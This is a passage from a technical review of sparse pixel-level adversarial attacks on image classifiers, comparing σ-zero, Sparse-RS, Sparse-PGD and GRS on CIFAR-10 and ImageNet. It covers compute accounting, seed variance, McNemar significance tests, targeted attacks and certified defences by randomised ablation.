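| Defended CIFAR-10 networks | Nine | Nine others from RobustBench, plus sAT and sTRADES |

Counting pixels instead of colour values puts σ-zero at a disadvantage in the second test. Twenty pixels contain 60 colour values, and a fixed-budget attack can use all of them. If σ-zero finds one adversarial example that changes 60 values in 20 pixels and another that changes 21 values in 21 pixels, it returns the second because it changes fewer values. That result counts as a failure at a limit of 20 pixels.

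A comparison of CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks supports this explanation. The table shows the share of images left unbroken:

| Limit and steps | Networks | σ-zero | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 colour values, 1,000 steps (2,000 queries for Sparse-RS) | 4 | 19% to 26% | 27% to 35% |
| 24 colour values, 5,000 steps (10,000 queries for Sparse-RS) | 3 of the same 4 | 16% to 22% | 17% to 23% |
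| 20 pixels, 10,000 steps or queries | 5 others | 19% to 28% | 6% to 16% |

σ-zero's results are similar in all three rows, so the papers roughly agree on what it can do. Sparse-RS improves twice. Extra queries bring it level with σ-zero, and it pulls ahead when it can change whole pixels. The last row covers different networks, however, so the second improvement may be partly due to them.

Three defended ImageNet networks appear in both papers, which removes that uncertainty. Here the limits are 150 colour values and 50 pixels, and 50 pixels contain exactly 150 colour values. The figures are again shares of unbroken images:

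| Network | Limit | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 150 colour values | 14.2% | 25.1% | 52.6% |
| XCiT-S12 | 50 pixels | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% |
| Wong ResNet50 | 150 colour values | 1.8% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Wong ResNet50 | 50 pixels | 6.9% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Salman ResNet18 | 150 colour values | 1.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Salman ResNet18 | 50 pixels | 5.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

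On XCiT-S12, σ-zero is well ahead when the limit counts colour values and well behind Sparse-PGD when it counts pixels. The number of steps is unlikely to be the cause. The ranking at 150 colour values stayed the same when Cinà and colleagues gave every attack five times as many steps, with σ-zero failing on 12.2% of images, Sparse-PGD on 21.6% and Sparse-RS on 48.3%. On the Wong network, σ-zero stays ahead of both rivals even when the limit counts pixels. The choice of unit therefore probably explains much of the conflict between the results, but its effect varies between networks.

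Published figures agree closely when the set-ups match. *Sparse-PGD* and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* both ran sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels on ten of the same defended CIFAR-10 networks. The robust accuracies they report differ by at most 1.2 percentage points, although one used the whole test set and the other used 1,000 or 2,000 images.

A direct test would run a version of σ-zero that counts pixels. Its smooth count could add up, over all pixels,

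s / (s + σ), where s is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel's three colours

and its threshold could reset whole pixels instead of single values. Running the original and the new version on the same nine networks, with the same images and 20-pixel limit, would show how much of the gap comes from the unit. Repeating the test at 1,000 and 10,000 steps would separate out the effect of running time. If the pixel version still left about 20% of images unbroken, the weakness would lie in σ-zero's search method.

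### Counting the cost

Attacks given the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation, so equal step counts do not make a comparison fair. A gradient attack usually makes a forward and a backward pass per step, while Sparse-RS makes only a forward pass. Some attacks also restart or tune their own settings. On one MNIST network in the σ-zero tests, a nominal 1,000 steps amounted to 6,280 passes for EAD, 2,000 for σ-zero and 770 for VFGA, which can stop early.

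AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts every forward and backward pass, stops each attack at the same maximum number of passes, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Keeping the best example matters because many implementations return the final image instead.

AttackBench and the σ-zero paper count a backward pass the same as a forward pass. The tests of GRS count it as two forward passes, which makes 1,000 steps of σ-zero equal to 3,000 queries of Sparse-RS. By that count, the 2,000 queries that Cinà and colleagues allowed Sparse-RS gave it a third less computation than σ-zero.

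Ranking attacks by clock time can give yet another order. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Sparse-RS took 277 to 423 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and projected Sparse-PGD took 117 to 172, although a step of Sparse-PGD counts as three times the work. This is probably due to differences in the code. Hardware and the network also affect the time. *Sparse-PGD* reports 42 minutes for the same attack on 1,000 images, using an older graphics card and sTRADES, a network on which the attack fails for most images and so runs for all 10,000 iterations.

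Results also depend on how an attack's computation is divided between runs. With 23,000 steps, which take about as much computation as the full sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, the earlier version of GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, level with it in four and weaker in one. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps, with an image counted as broken if either succeeded, did better than the single long run in nine of the 13 settings and took slightly less computation.

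### Chance differences

Most of these attacks make random choices, so running one again with a different seed (the number that initializes the random number generator) breaks a slightly different set of images. For GRS on ImageNet at 50 pixels, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over three seeds was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, so a lead of half a point in a single run may be luck. Researchers who keep the best result for each image over several seeds get a stronger attack, but they have to count all the runs when they report how much computation it uses.

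A comparison is more precise if both attacks run on the same images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be like a fair coin toss between them. The test computes how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be.

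Two results on the undefended ImageNet network, each from 1,000 images, show why the pairing matters:

| Pixel limit | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Broken only by GRS | Broken only by the ensemble | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6 | 13 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

The gap is slightly larger at 50 pixels, but only the result at 100 pixels is significant at the usual 5% level. The result at 100 pixels is like six tosses of a fair coin that all land the same way, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. The result at 50 pixels is like a split of 6 to 13, which is common with a fair coin. In the invented set of ten images, A alone breaks one image at 20 pixels and B alone breaks two, which is no evidence that B is stronger.

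Eighteen comparisons at the 5% level would also produce about one significant difference by chance, even if the attacks were equally effective. GRS and the ensemble differed significantly in nine of the 18, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern. The test accounts only for the choice of images, so it cannot show that the result would hold on other networks.

Choosing an attack's settings on the test images would bias the comparison, and no significance test would detect the bias. The developers of GRS therefore used separate images to compare nine variants on two ImageNet networks, and kept the best. It beat the earlier version by 3.2 and 1.8 points on those images and by 2.3 and 2.8 points on new ones, so the improvement was not just a result of fitting the images used to choose it.

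### Attacks with a chosen target

The recent results above, including those for σ-zero, FastJSMA and GRS, are all for untargeted attacks. *Sparse-PGD* explains that its ensemble leaves out targeted runs because longer untargeted runs succeeded on more images with the same total number of backward passes.

That choice makes sense for measuring robust accuracy, since any error counts, but it doesn't show how many pixels these attacks would need to change to force a particular label. The targeted ImageNet results described earlier, for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, Sparse-RS and GreedyFool, date from 2016 to 2020.

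The ranking of attacks may also differ between untargeted and targeted tests. In the targeted ImageNet tests, PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS when both could change 150 colour values. In the untargeted σ-zero tests on a defended CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 24 colour values, PDPGD succeeded on 26.8% of images and Sparse-RS on 72.5%. Because the datasets, limits and networks differ, this comparison is only a reason not to assume that the untargeted ranking holds for targeted attacks.

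Targeted tests also need a different measure, the attack's success rate, because robust accuracy does not show whether the network output the label the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants a stop sign classified as "speed limit" and the network outputs "yield", the network is wrong but the attack has still failed. The success rate is informative only if the researchers state how they chose the targets and leave out images that already had the target label.

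### Limits from the other side

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on more images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes that certified L0 defences provide a lower limit. A certificate guarantees that no change of up to k pixels can alter the model's label for a given image.

Randomised ablation is one way to obtain such a guarantee. The classifier makes many copies of the image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels visible, labels every copy and returns the most common label. An attacker can influence only the copies that show at least one altered pixel.

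Take a CIFAR-10 image with 50 of its 1,024 pixels visible in each copy. If the attacker changes five pixels, the share of possible copies that show at least one of them is

1 − (974/1,024 × 973/1,023 × 972/1,022 × 971/1,021 × 970/1,020) = 22.2%

If the original label has more than 72.2% of the votes, it keeps a majority whatever colours the attacker picks. In practice, the votes come from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

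With 20 altered pixels, the share of affected copies rises to 63.6%, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. To make a certificate possible, each copy would have to show at most 34 pixels, which makes the images harder to label. A certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network that sees the whole image. Certified accuracy and robust accuracy under attack are therefore lower and upper bounds on the true value only if both are measured for the same classifier, images and pixel limit.
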